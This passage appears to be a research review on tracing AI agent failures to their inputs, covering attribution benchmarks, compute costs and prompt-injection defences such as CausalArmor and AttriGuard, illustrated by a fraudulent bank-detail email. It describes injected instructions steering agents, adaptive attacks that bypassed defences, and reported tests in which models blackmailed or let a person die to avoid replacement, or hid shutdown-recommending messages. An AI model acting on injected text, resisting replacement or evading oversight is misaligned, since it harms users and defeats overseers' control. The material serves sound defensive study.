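In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find faulty steps. It found 63.3% of them in runs like those it had learned from, but only 20.1% on Who&When. The training labels came from Zhang and colleagues' AgenTracer, which corrects or corrupts individual steps, so the network may have learned signs of those edits that do not appear in natural failures. Its predictions still helped a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which found 22.3% of the faulty steps on Who&When without them and 43.5% with them.

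### What the agent was reading

Who&When records what the agents wrote but leaves out much of what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of Who&When cases cannot be reliably attributed from those logs. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with the full input to every step and a working copy of each system.

A model that could search these complete records identified the right step 30.3% of the time. It was right 19% of the time without the inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the description of the system. An overseer searching for an outside observation depends on the inputs even more, because they contain the observation.

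Re-running the system to check the most likely steps raised the score to 33.3%, matching the labeled step in six more of the 220 failures. The gain was small partly because the score counts only the labeled step as correct. Re-running can show that changing a step prevents the failure, but this may be true of several steps.

Which step is labeled as the cause depends on the benchmark's convention. TraceElephant assigns a failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the error and missed it. If the company had given a second agent the task of verifying new bank details, TraceElephant would assign the failure to that agent for approving the fraudulent account, whereas another benchmark might assign it to the payments agent for recording the account. Before discussion, agreement among TraceElephant's annotators on the faulty step was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement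 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### What a correct answer shows

All of these benchmarks except the AgenTracer data take their correct answers from people or models who read the record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such labels cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to restore the agent's state partway through a run, change only the suspected part of its history, and let the agent continue.

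Without that test, a method can score poorly even when it finds a real influence. Readers would label the email as the primary cause of the payments agent's transfer, so leave-one-out would score zero for ranking the note first, even though its measurement is correct. A low Hit@1 may therefore mean that a method made an error, or that it correctly measured something other than what the label describes.

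The labels can also name a cause that had no effect. Suppose a model's context contains an injected instruction to disclose a customer's records, but the model would have disclosed them anyway. A reader would label the instruction as the cause, and a method that pointed to it would get full credit. This may especially inflate the scores of language models that read transcripts, because a language model also drafted the labels and may have flagged the same text. Claude's 98.8% on unsafe behaviour shows close agreement with the labels, but no one has tested how many of those injections changed the agent's action.

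Liu and colleagues give the best information on how uncertain such labels are. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of 109 shared cases, but they were checking a model's proposed answer, which makes agreement easier than labelling from scratch. At least one reviewer flagged 246 of the 1,396 labels (17.6%) because another source was also plausible. The reviewers then agreed on a single answer for each.

These disputed labels account for some of the errors but not most. On the 839 test questions with undisputed labels, the proxy system scored 70.4% and Claude 67.9%, so both were still wrong about three times in ten. Judging from the totals, they scored about 40% and 29% on the other 202. Which system did better is less certain, because Claude leads on the undisputed questions by 66.4% to 65.0% if each type of question counts equally.

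A benchmark's design can also produce an apparent finding. In ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs that test attacks, the designers placed the attack in responses from online services in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that these responses carried 84.9% of the instructions that succeeded. That share reflects how the designers distributed the attacks, not which inputs agents are most likely to obey.

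Annotators may label a step as faulty even when no single step made the failure unavoidable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) checks failed runs for a point of no return, a step after which the remaining correct actions could no longer produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. On conventional labels, simple rules based only on a step's position scored as high as 96.4% in one group of tasks. On the 66 verified failures, they scored 44.2%, about the same as the random baseline of 42.5%. A method can therefore score well on conventional labels by learning where annotators tend to place the blame.

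### Labels from planted errors

Researchers know the origin of a failure if they cause it themselves. For *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), the researchers replayed the first part of each successful run exactly, introduced one error and let the run continue to failure. This produced 12,326 failed trajectories from 26 benchmarks. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), the method reuses stored tool results and checks replays in the browser to keep the replayed part unchanged.

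The trajectories provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. *CatchBench* (2026) leaves the collection out of its tests partly because several failures can start from the same successful run, and the released data do not identify which failures share a run. If each run supplied ten failures and a method's results on failures from the same run had a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 trajectories would provide about as much evidence as 182 independent ones.

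Exact replay also needs checking against the original run, because restored copies can agree with each other and still differ from it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent's environment at 24 points, restored each one five times and continued with a fixed sequence of actions. The restored copies always agreed with each other. But when tools failed at random 5% of the time, the copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases, and at a failure rate of 20% they diverged in 20 cases. The saved state left out the position of the random-number generator that decided which tool calls failed, and restoring that position removed every difference.

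*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis without using a labelled step. The diagnosis gets credit if acting on it changes the outcome of a re-run, and the result is compared with a re-run that keeps the original action. This rewards useful repairs, even if they aren't made at the earliest cause.

### Planting an observation in a long run

Who&When Pro plants mistakes in agents' actions. To test whether methods can trace an action to an outside observation, researchers would have to plant the observation in what an agent reads. AgentDojo does this with prompt injections, but its runs are short and the planted text usually states the harmful act openly. Shah also plants causes, but in simulated runs of about three steps that don't use a language model.

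A suitable benchmark would start with long runs in which the agent behaves well. Researchers would insert a message at an early step, such as a change of bank details, and let the agent continue many times, then repeat this with a harmless message of similar length. They would label the planted message as the cause of any harm that followed it. In the payments example, harm occurs in 80% of runs with the planted message and 4% without it. The probability of necessity is then 0.95, so about one label in twenty would be wrong. If the rates were 60% and 30%, the probability would be 0.5, and half of the harmful runs might have gone wrong anyway. Planting a cause therefore gives a reliable label only when the harm is rare without it.

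This design would answer several questions that existing benchmarks leave open. Researchers could place the same message 5, 50 or 200 steps before the act to measure the effect of distance alone. They could let the software compact the context in only some runs, to see how often a method can follow a cause through a summary. They could also add a second copy of the message that the agent never opens, or a log entry that reveals the fraud without influencing the agent, and see which methods mistake it for the cause.

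The re-runs would measure the direct and total effects of both the planted message and the agent's notes about it, so researchers could score each method against the quantity it is meant to estimate instead of a single correct answer. Leave-one-out would then get credit for finding the notes when the question concerns the finished record, but not when it concerns the origin of the harm.

Some of the test runs should contain no observation that caused the action. Chen and colleagues always label one primary cause, and A3Bench always has one source, so neither test penalizes a method for attributing every action to some input. Researchers could add models trained to misbehave regardless of what they read, and count how often each method still attributes the misbehavior to a message.

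No benchmark published by early December 2026 appears to combine these features for runs of hundreds of steps. The closest available figure for a harmful act with a cause more than one step back is 37%, for leave-one-out. That figure comes from short runs, and nobody tested the labels by intervention.

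## What does each method cost as the trajectory grows?

Most benchmark runs are short enough for investigators to use almost any attribution method. Over hundreds of steps, the methods differ more in how much compute they need, because some grow in proportion to the length of the record and others with its square. Suppose the payments agent's record has 200 components of 1,000 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens. Half are the agent's own steps and half are observations. The transfer takes 100 tokens.

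### How a stored prefix saves work

To score an action, a model first has to process the record that precedes it. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which attention uses when the model processes later tokens. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so adding text at the end does not change them. Software can therefore store them in a key-value cache and process only the new text.

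Caching suits reveal-in-order scoring because each version of the record extends the previous one. The model processes the 200,000 tokens once and scores the 100-token transfer after each of the 200 components, for a total of 220,000 tokens. Without the cache, it would reprocess the record from the beginning each time, for a total of about 20 million tokens.

Leave-one-out removal benefits less from caching. Deleting component 50 leaves the first 49 unchanged, but the model has to process all the later text again, because the cached keys and values for that text may carry information from the deleted component. On average that is half the record, so the cache reduces the total from about 40 million tokens to 20 million. AttriBoT (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel) also calculates that caching should halve the work, but measures a speed-up of only 1.6 times.

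ContextCite gains little from the cache because its random removals usually change the record near the start. But it can save computation by using fewer removals than there are components. With 64 removals that each keep half the record, it processes 64 × 100,100, or about 6.4 million tokens. With the 500 removals used in the TracLLM tests, it would process about 50 million tokens, more than leave-one-out does.

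In the table, n is the number of components, T the tokens in each and A the tokens in the action.

| Method | Tokens processed | Payments run |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal-in-order, stored prefix | nT + nA | 220,000 |
| ContextCite, R removals | R(nT/2 + A) | 6.4 million (R = 64) |
| Leave-one-out, stored prefix | about n²T/2 + nA | 20 million |
| Leave-one-out, no stored prefix | about n²T + nA | 40 million |
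| Shapley values, P random orders, no stored prefix | about P(n²T/2 + nA) | 400 million (P = 20) |

If the run were twice as long, reveal-in-order scoring would need 440,000 tokens and leave-one-out 80 million.

### Why long contexts cost more than token counts suggest

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. *ResidualKV* (2026) notes that the cache's memory grows in proportion to the context, while the attention computation grows with its square. In the payments run, leave-one-out with a stored prefix processes about three times as many tokens as ContextCite but makes about eight times as many attention comparisons, partly because its records are twice as long. The stored prefix also saves half of leave-one-out's tokens but only a third of its comparisons, because the skipped text comes early in the record, where each token has fewer others before it.

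The amount of computation also depends on the size of the model. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel estimate the arithmetic, excluding attention, as twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that rule, running 20 million tokens through a 2-billion-parameter proxy takes about as much arithmetic as running 570,000 through a 70-billion-parameter model. But the whole record must fit in the proxy's context window. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the default model in the TracLLM tests, accepts at most 128,000 tokens, so this record would not fit.

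### Measured times

Liu and colleagues timed four methods on A3Bench, their collection of auditing questions, using three small proxy models. The table gives the average seconds per question.

| Method | Passes through the model | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64 forward | 9.9 | 16.0 | 11.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 41 forward | 9.6 | 12.9 | 11.1 |
| Reveal-in-order | 41 forward | 6.1 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
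| Liu and colleagues' gradient method | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The gradient method was the fastest because one backward pass scores every token, however many components there are. But the comparison probably understates the speed of reveal-in-order scoring, which used 41 passes and took somewhat more than half as long as leave-one-out. Those figures suggest that the test did not store the prefix. With a stored prefix, reveal-in-order scoring would need little more than one forward pass over the record, and might well have been the fastest of the four methods.

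Asking a large commercial model to read the whole log took from 10.5 seconds with GPT-4.1 to 36.9 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote about 2,500 tokens per answer. Liu and colleagues' full system took 7.4 seconds, running three proxies one after another on a single GPU. The commercial models ran on their providers' hardware, so these times measure how long an auditor would wait, not how much computation each approach needs.

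Gradients require more memory than removal methods because working backwards through the model normally means storing intermediate results from every layer. These results grow with the length of the record. Qian and colleagues ran out of memory on their long cases when they computed gradient saliency with a 70-billion-parameter model. They reported its accuracy only for the cases that finished, so the score excludes the runs on which an overseer would most need help. A small proxy model can handle longer records before running out of memory, but its memory use still grows with length.

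The TracLLM tests by Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of how running time grows with document length. Documents averaged 11,214 words in one dataset and 18,409 in another, or 1.64 times as many. Leave-one-out took 192 seconds per answer on the shorter documents and 464 on the longer ones, or 2.4 times as long, compared with 2.7 times if running time grew with the square of the length. ContextCite, with a fixed 500 removals, took only 1.6 times as long, rising from 411 to 648 seconds. Scoring each passage alone took about five seconds on either dataset, since the model never had to read the passages together.

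### Re-running the agent

Re-running takes far more compute and time. Suppose the payments agent took 100 steps and investigators restart it 20 times from each one. If an average of 50 steps remain after each restart, the agent runs 100 × 20 × 50 = 100,000 new steps. At 1,000 tokens per step, the model writes about 100 million tokens, and the agent may make as many as 100,000 tool calls. At one second per call, the calls alone would take almost 28 hours if they ran one after another. The number of new steps grows with the square of the run's length, because a longer run has more restart points and more steps left after each.

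Generating those 100 million tokens takes more computing time than processing the same number in a removal test, because a model can process recorded text in parallel but has to write new text one token at a time. It also has to process the context before each step, which would add up to roughly 13 billion tokens over the 100,000 steps without a stored prefix to limit the processing to new text.

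An investigator can replay the steps before a restart point without calling the model. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a replay tool that returns recorded model and tool results, except for the parts the investigator chooses to run live. Replay saves no calls after the restart point, because the agent has to make new decisions there.

Resampling the agent's steps also doesn't show whether the fraudulent email caused the late action, since every new decision still follows that email. Replacing each of the 100 observations in turn and re-running the agent 20 times from that point would take roughly another 100,000 steps. Investigators could compare these runs with the earlier ones, which show what happens after each original observation.

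Shapley values over re-runs take even more computation. With 20 random orders, 100 steps to add in each order and 20 runs per addition, Shah's method would need 40,000 runs. If the agent makes about half its decisions afresh in each run, that is 2 million decisions. Shah limits the total computation rather than reusing results between orders, because reuse would make the estimates look more certain than they are. Shah also avoids the common shortcut of stopping partway through an order, since it could skip a decisive late step.

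### Faster removal: AttriBoT and TracLLM

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel speed up leave-one-out by deleting groups of components before individual ones. For the payments run, investigators could divide the record into 20 groups of ten components and delete each group in turn. They would then shorten the record to the two groups with the largest effects and delete those 20 components one at a time. This would take about 4.4 million tokens, compared with 40 million for ordinary leave-one-out, if neither method used a stored prefix.

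The shortcut assumes that deleting a group has about the same effect as the sum of its members' separate effects. This assumption held well for paragraphs in a question-answering dataset, where the correlation was 0.97. It fails for the payments agent's email and note because either can replace the other. If both are in the same group, that group scores highly, but each looks unimportant again when the investigators delete it separately. If they are in different groups, both groups may score near zero, and the investigators may discard the cause.

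AttriBoT can also replace the target model with a smaller one from the same family. Scores from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter version and at 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter version. A more cautious option is to use the small model to shortlist passages and the large model to score the shortlist. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-ranked passages included 85% of the ones that stood out in the large model's scores, so the other 15% would be dropped before the large model scored them.

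Together, these techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so that it took about one-thirtieth of the time needed to generate the answer. The tests used questions about documents, with small and large models trained in similar ways. A hosted model may have no small, open counterpart trained in a similar way.

TracLLM searches by repeated halving and can use Shapley values. Investigators choose K, the number of components to find. The method halves the record until there are more than K groups. It then scores the groups, keeps the K highest-scoring ones and halves those, and it repeats these three steps until each group contains one component. With K = 5, the payments record would start as eight groups of 25 and need six rounds. Each random order would take about 2.3 million tokens instead of 20 million, because later rounds use only the text that remains.

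On the dataset with the longer documents, TracLLM took 645 seconds per answer, while Shapley values from 20 random orders took 4,280 seconds for similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues estimated from a single example that Shapley values would take 18 times as long as TracLLM at 40,000 words. They still recommend TracLLM only where speed is not the main concern, such as an investigation after an attack.

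The search can discard a cause in an early round. If the fraudulent email shares a group with a warning about changed bank details, their effects may cancel, and the search may discard both. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley values finds all the responsible texts if K is large enough and one of two conditions holds: any one of those texts produces the output alone, or the output requires all of them. The proof does not cover a record in which one message encourages the transfer and another discourages it.

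### Bisection over re-run points

Investigators can search re-run points in a similar way. If the chance of the transfer starts low and jumps once during the run, they can restart the agent in the middle, check whether the chance has already risen, and repeat the search in the half that contains the jump. Seven restart points narrow 100 steps to one. With 20 continuations at each point and 50 steps left on average, that takes about 7,000 agent steps, compared with 100,000 for restarting at every step.

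Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tried a more careful version on 47 failed runs of a software-repair agent, most of them between 50 and 100 steps long. They estimated the chance of success at regular points, using eight continuations at each, then bisected up to three intervals where it seemed to fall by at least 0.25. They confirmed the largest drop with 32 continuations on each side, then looked for the point after which success stayed unlikely. This took 276 continuations per run on average, plus 55 to test steps that language models had flagged as mistakes.

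Even so, the search usually missed the exact step. In simulations based on the measured results, it picked the step with the largest drop 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. Skipping the confirmation reduced the number of continuations to 147, but the search then found the exact step only 16% of the time. Eight continuations are too few to reliably distinguish a real drop from chance. If the true success rate is 50% at both ends of an interval, a drop of 25 percentage points or more will still appear about 23% of the time.

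Gradual failures also made it harder to find one decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps and no single drop accounted for half of the loss, so the search had several similar candidates. The point of no return was a more stable target, but it only shows when the run was lost and doesn't identify the cause.

Bisection can also miss a large change. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a small Microsoft language model, describes a similar search for the tokens that most affect whether an answer is correct. This search is guaranteed to find them all only if the chance of success moves almost steadily in one direction. Suppose a fraudulent email raises the chance of the transfer at step 20, a warning lowers it again at step 40, and a second fraudulent message raises it at step 90. At step 50 the chance is the same as at the start, so a simple bisection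 discards the first half and never finds the first email, even if the second message worked only because the first had made the account number look familiar.

These methods also depend on restoring the agent's exact state. Shen and colleagues managed this for 70 of 94 recorded runs. They could not include the other 24 in the search because those runs printed values that changed each time, such as random identifiers.

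### A sensible order of use

Re-runs take more compute than screening, so it makes sense to screen the whole record first and re-run only a few candidates. There is some evidence that this can work. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) trained a predictor to choose which events in a log to re-run. On unfamiliar kinds of log, its top five choices included 93% of the events that replay marked as having a large effect. But the replay used to label those events did not include the random variation of a real agent, and the predictor needed labelled logs to learn from.

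Shen and colleagues found a less encouraging result when a language model did the screening. They simulated a search that began with the step GPT-6.1 Sol had named as the agent's mistake. That step passed the test in only 40 of 940 trials. The average number of continuations fell only from 276 to 255, and accuracy did not improve. Finding a planted instruction may be easier than finding a subtle mistake, but investigators should not rely on a single screening method.

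For the payments run, they could start with reveal-in-order scoring. Scoring a payment to the old account at the same points adds only 20,000 tokens and shows which components favour the new account. They could also ask a language model where the account number came from, and search the record for earlier appearances of that number. They should keep any component that one of these methods ranks highly, because the later tests won't examine a cause that screening discards.

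With ten candidates left, they can delete each one and each pair, which takes 55 removals and at most 11 million tokens. This would show that the email and the note can replace each other. They should then trace the agent's own notes back to outside observations.

If five observations remain, 20 runs with each original and 20 with a harmless replacement take about 10,000 agent steps, a tenth of the number needed to restart from every step. Investigators can reduce this further by stopping each run as soon as the agent attempts the fraudulent transfer. If none of the five seems to matter, they can replace all five at once to check whether some duplicate each other. If the agent still pays the fraudster, they can replace the other observations in large groups and divide only the groups whose replacement makes the transfer less likely.

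## Does strong influence show that an observation was to blame?

Replacing the fraudulent email and re-running the payments agent shows that the email raised the probability of the transfer from 0.04 to 0.80. If the supplier really had changed banks, a genuine email with the new account number might have raised the probability just as much, and the transfer would have been correct. Strong influence therefore doesn't show that anything went wrong. This matters especially for security systems that measure influence while an agent is running and intervene when outside text has too much.

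### Weighing the user's request against outside text

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, apply leave-one-out removal just before an agent takes a privileged action, such as sending a message or running a command. They expect a legitimate action to depend mainly on the user's request, and an injected one to depend mainly on some piece of outside text. Their method, also called CausalArmor, has four steps:

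1. Use a proxy model to compute leave-one-out scores for the user's request and for each tool result, and divide them by the number of tokens in the proposed action.
2. Flag every tool result S for which Δ_S > Δ_U − τ, where Δ_S and Δ_U are the scores of that result and of the user's request. With τ = 0, this flags any result that matters more than the request. A larger τ flags more results.
3. Have a language model rewrite the flagged results to remove instructions and keep facts, and blank out the agent's own reasoning after the first flagged result.
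4. Let the agent choose its action again.

On AgentDojo, CausalArmor cut the success rate of the benchmark's main attack on a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent from 32.5% to 0.6%. The agent completed 56% of ordinary tasks, up from 54% without the defence, but took 30% longer. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack's success rate fell from 2.3% to zero, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 89% to 82%.

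Much of this protection probably comes from the rewriting. PromptArmor, a defence that cleans every tool result, also held the main attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash to a 0.6% success rate. But an agent using it completed only 41% of ordinary tasks and took 2.4 times as long as an undefended agent. The attribution score mainly limited how often the rewriting was needed.

Blanking out the reasoning helps because the agent may already have adopted the injected goal in its own words. Without this step, the average success rate of attacks rose from 0.3% to 1.75%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might in theory spread influence across tool results so thinly that none stands out, but they consider this hard to do in ordinary language.

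CausalArmor could miss the payments agent's email, which has a leave-one-out score of only 0.03 at the transfer. If deleting the user's instruction to pay bills cut the transfer's probability from 0.80 to 0.10, that instruction would score 2.08 and would appear to dominate. CausalArmor would be more likely to catch the email if the company treated writing the note as a privileged action, since the email would be the only source of the account number at that point.

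### Removing the commands and keeping the facts

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the agent would still make a tool call if outside text were no longer worded as commands. Whenever the agent proposes a call, the AttriGuard system queries the same model again with a prompt that keeps all the agent's earlier actions but includes outside text that a language model has rewritten. The rewriting turns structures that look like executable code into plain descriptions, and direct address into reported speech. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..."

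AttriGuard then compares the two responses. If the second contains the same call with the same details, AttriGuard allows the call. If it doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If it uses the tool with different details, another language model judges whether the original call fits the user's task.

On AgentDojo, four standard attacks succeeded up to 33% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and up to 22% against Llama 3.3 70B. None succeeded with AttriGuard. With it, Gemini completed 67% of ordinary tasks, up from 58%, but Llama completed 54%, down from 60%, and the agents took about three times as long. He et al. warn that false alarms are more likely on long tasks, because every legitimate call has to pass the test.

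Attackers who knew how the defence worked and could revise their text across 200 attempts succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini and 6 of 61 with Llama. In every successful case, the goal was to make the agent visit a particular website. The agent could plausibly have done this to gather information for the user, so the attackers didn't need to command it.

AttriGuard excludes cases in which the user hands the decision to the outside text, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. The payments case is close to these. The fraudulent email can make a false claim without giving any command, and AttriGuard's rewriting is designed to preserve factual claims. The agent's note also stays in the second prompt, so the transfer would probably pass the test.

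### The same action with a different source

Both systems treat some kinds of influence as a sign of attack. To test that assumption, Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases around four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. In one case, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user provides Alice's account number in one version, and a legitimate banking tool provides it in the other. The permission, the transfer and its intended effect are the same in both versions.

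The researchers scored each version as CausalArmor does, using the support from the user's request minus the support from outside text. A version with a lower score looks more like an attack. They also scored an unauthorised version of each action, such as sending the money to Mallory instead of Alice.

| Result | Llama 3.3 70B as scorer | Gemma 3 12B as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that moved towards "attack" when a tool supplied the value | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
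| Average change in score from that move | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average difference between the unauthorised action and the authorised one with a tool-supplied value | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases in which the harmless move changed the score more | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Cases in which the harmless move changed a decision at τ = 0 | 20 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

On average, moving the account number from the user to the tool changed the score more than making the action unauthorised did. With Gemma this was true in only slightly more than half of the cases, so the results varied a lot from case to case. The relative size of the two effects also depends on how the researchers built the cases. The last row matters more in practice, because every changed decision went from allowing a legitimate action to flagging it.

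No threshold on the score separated all the unauthorised actions from the authorised ones. A threshold that flagged no authorised actions flagged only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

The score correctly measured influence. At least 96% of the average change came from the account number or other value that had moved, and the action did depend on the tool for that value. That dependence doesn't show that the action lacked permission.

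### What happened when defences acted on the signal

In a test where outside text conflicted with the user's request, Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard ten times on each authorised action and ten times on its unauthorised counterpart. It blocked 113 of 240 authorised actions (47.1%) and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones (36.3%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a block rate 36.3 percentage points lower for unauthorised actions to one 14.6 points higher. The test therefore does not show that AttriGuard blocks authorised actions more often than unauthorised ones, and it gives no evidence that it blocks unauthorised actions more often.

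The reason is that more unauthorised calls than authorised ones skipped the judge. The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it reviewed and 66% of the authorised ones, but 138 unauthorised calls and 70 authorised ones passed automatically because the second query had produced exactly the same call. The conflicting text may still have influenced the second query after the rewriting, although the researchers did not establish this.

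They also tested AgentWatcher, in which a language model applies written rules to the most influential text. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48.

AttriGuard performed better in complete runs. On 14 tasks with conflicting text, each repeated five times, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The agents achieved what the user had authorised in 38 runs without it and 47 with it, though this increase could be due to chance. However, in all nine cases in which AttriGuard mistakenly blocked an authorised action, the agent failed to achieve the outcome the user had authorised.

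These results have two limits. Ahad and colleagues reconstructed CausalArmor's score from the published description because the code was not available. They also supplied the unauthorised actions in the matched cases themselves, and an agent might rarely have proposed those actions. The block rates of 47.1% and 36.3% therefore don't estimate what a company would see in normal use.

Ordinary benchmark tasks often depend on tools, though. In a separate set of 29 harmless decisions, the user's request was the dominant influence in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 17% of cases where the agent had to look it up. In another small test of the reconstructed method, 18 of 26 harmless decisions triggered the rewriting step, which took about 2.4 seconds on average. A false alarm in CausalArmor therefore adds a delay and may remove useful text, but unlike one in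 AttriGuard, it does not directly block the action.

### Influence and authority

Influence is what shaped an action, and authority is the right to decide it. In the Alice example, the banking tool influenced the transfer by supplying the account number, but the user decided who would receive the money. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) writes the distinction as

Induced(call, observation) ⇏ Permitted(call)

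An observation can lead the agent to propose a call without giving it permission to make that call. A security violation occurs when the agent carries out a call that the user's request and the legitimate work so far do not permit. This definition does not depend on how strongly any observation influenced the agent.

Knowing that a source is trustworthy doesn't show whether an observation from it was to blame either. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager. If a trusted source supplies somebody else's address, the address will pass a check on the source, although the user never authorised that recipient.

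Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, study agents that choose between competing software packages using descriptions written by their publishers. One publisher's description makes a false claim about a rival package. Louck et al. identify four questions that a defence could use to assess such text. The table applies versions of them to the fraudulent email and to a genuine one announcing a new account.

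| Question | Fraudulent email | Genuine email |
|---|---|---|
| Did it arrive through an ordinary channel? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it influence the transfer? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the transfer appear to serve the user's request? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the sender entitled to change the supplier's bank details? | No | Yes |

The two emails differ only in the answer to the last question. Louck and colleagues examined twelve published defences and found that none addressed it. Their own check compares the publisher's identity with the subject of each claim, because a publisher may describe its own package but has no authority to declare a rival's package abandoned. The check stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had succeeded without it, and changed none of 348 honest selections. The payments agent would need a reliable way to verify who sent the email, such as calling the supplier on a number the company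 already has.

Authority alone does not settle who is to blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on psychological theories in which someone can cause an outcome without being responsible for it, and be responsible without being blameworthy. Knowledge, intentions and freedom of action also matter. If an employee had forwarded the fraudulent email in good faith, it could have influenced the agent just as much, but the employee would deserve far less blame than the fraudster.

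### Joining influence to rules about permission

Defenders of influence-based systems can point out that the signal responds to attacks. In the tests by Ahad and colleagues, unauthorised actions looked more like attacks on average under both scoring models, and AttriGuard greatly reduced unauthorised outcomes in complete runs. A system can also use the signal to select actions for closer review, then apply a separate rule to decide whether they are permitted.

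*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* presents SARA, a system that records which observations suggested particular actions without assuming that those observations are malicious. Before a suspect call with real-world effects goes ahead, SARA checks whether the user's goal and the results of earlier authorised calls support it. Attacks succeeded no more than 0.63% of the time in the four main tests.

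Under another of SARA's rules, a value suggested by an untrusted message does not become authorised just because it appears again later in the record. The account number would therefore not become safe to use if the payments agent copied it into a note.

Other systems apply permission rules to individual details. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, compare a graph of where each detail came from with a second graph of what the user's request allows. They build the second graph without showing the model any outside text, so an injected instruction cannot alter it. *ToolFence* (2026) gives a language model the source of each detail and tells the model to refuse a call when uncertain.

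These rules still depend on trusted sources being accurate. Louck and colleagues note that an attacker can defeat the graph comparison by corrupting the data behind an approved tool. In the earlier example, the fraudster altered the supplier database, so the false account number would come from the source that the rules allow.

### When the model's disposition was also needed

In some cases, no single input is enough to cause the harm. Suppose the user has told the payments agent to pay every invoice on the day it arrives, the email gives new bank details, and the model tends to accept such details without checking them. The transfer has a probability of 0.80 when all three conditions hold, and 0.04 otherwise.

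| Model | User's goal | Email | Probability of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pay the same day | Fraudulent | 0.80 |
| Original | No deadline | Fraudulent | 0.04 |
| Original | Pay the same day | Neutral | 0.04 |
| More cautious | Pay the same day | Fraudulent | 0.04 |

Changing any one of the three (the goal, the email or the model's disposition) lowers the probability by 0.76. A Shapley calculation that includes all three would give each about 0.25. But methods that rank inputs keep the model fixed, so they can vary only the goal and the email, and would give each 0.38. Those two scores add up to 0.76, so the ranking appears to explain the whole drop, although the model's disposition was just as necessary as either input.

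Anthropic's tests of agents in a simulated company show how much the choice of model can matter. *Agentic Misalignment* describes agents that received harmless requests, such as helping to manage email, and no instruction to do harm. Some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, or when their goals conflicted with the company's plans. In another scenario, an agent could prevent its replacement by letting a person die. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that DeepSeek-R1 let the person die 94% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. The threat of replacement might rank as the strongest influence on DeepSeek-R1's choice, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 faced the same threat. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the harmful behaviour in its original blackmail tests.

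However, a model's share of the responsibility varies with the input. In the CausalArmor tests without a defence, the main attack succeeded 32.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.3% against Claude Sonnet 4. A differently worded attack succeeded 7.1% of the time against Gemini and 19.0% against Claude. Gemini was worse than Claude at ordinary tasks, so some of those attacks may have failed because it could not carry them out.

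Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tried to separate the effects of inputs from the tendencies of models. At the UK AI Security Institute, they varied twelve features of the agent's situation across 23 models and 11 settings. They then estimated how each feature affected the chance of an unsanctioned act, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the AI down. When they combined models, they used

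log-odds of the act = b(model, setting) + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

The c terms are the effects of the twelve features, and b is a separate baseline for each model in each setting. A ranking of inputs compares the c terms and leaves out b, which reflects the model's disposition but also everything else about the setting.

The baseline rate of misbehavior also affects how influential an input appears. A feature that doubles the odds of misbehavior raises its probability from 1% to about 2% in a model that rarely misbehaves, but from 33% to 50% in one that often does. Measured in percentage points, the feature looks about seventeen times as influential in the second model.

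The same input can have opposite effects on different models. Järviniemi and colleagues found that adding irrelevant material made Anthropic's models more likely to act in unsanctioned ways and Meta's less likely, while Google's barely changed. They had adjusted the settings to provoke misbehaviour, so the effects may differ in size in ordinary use.

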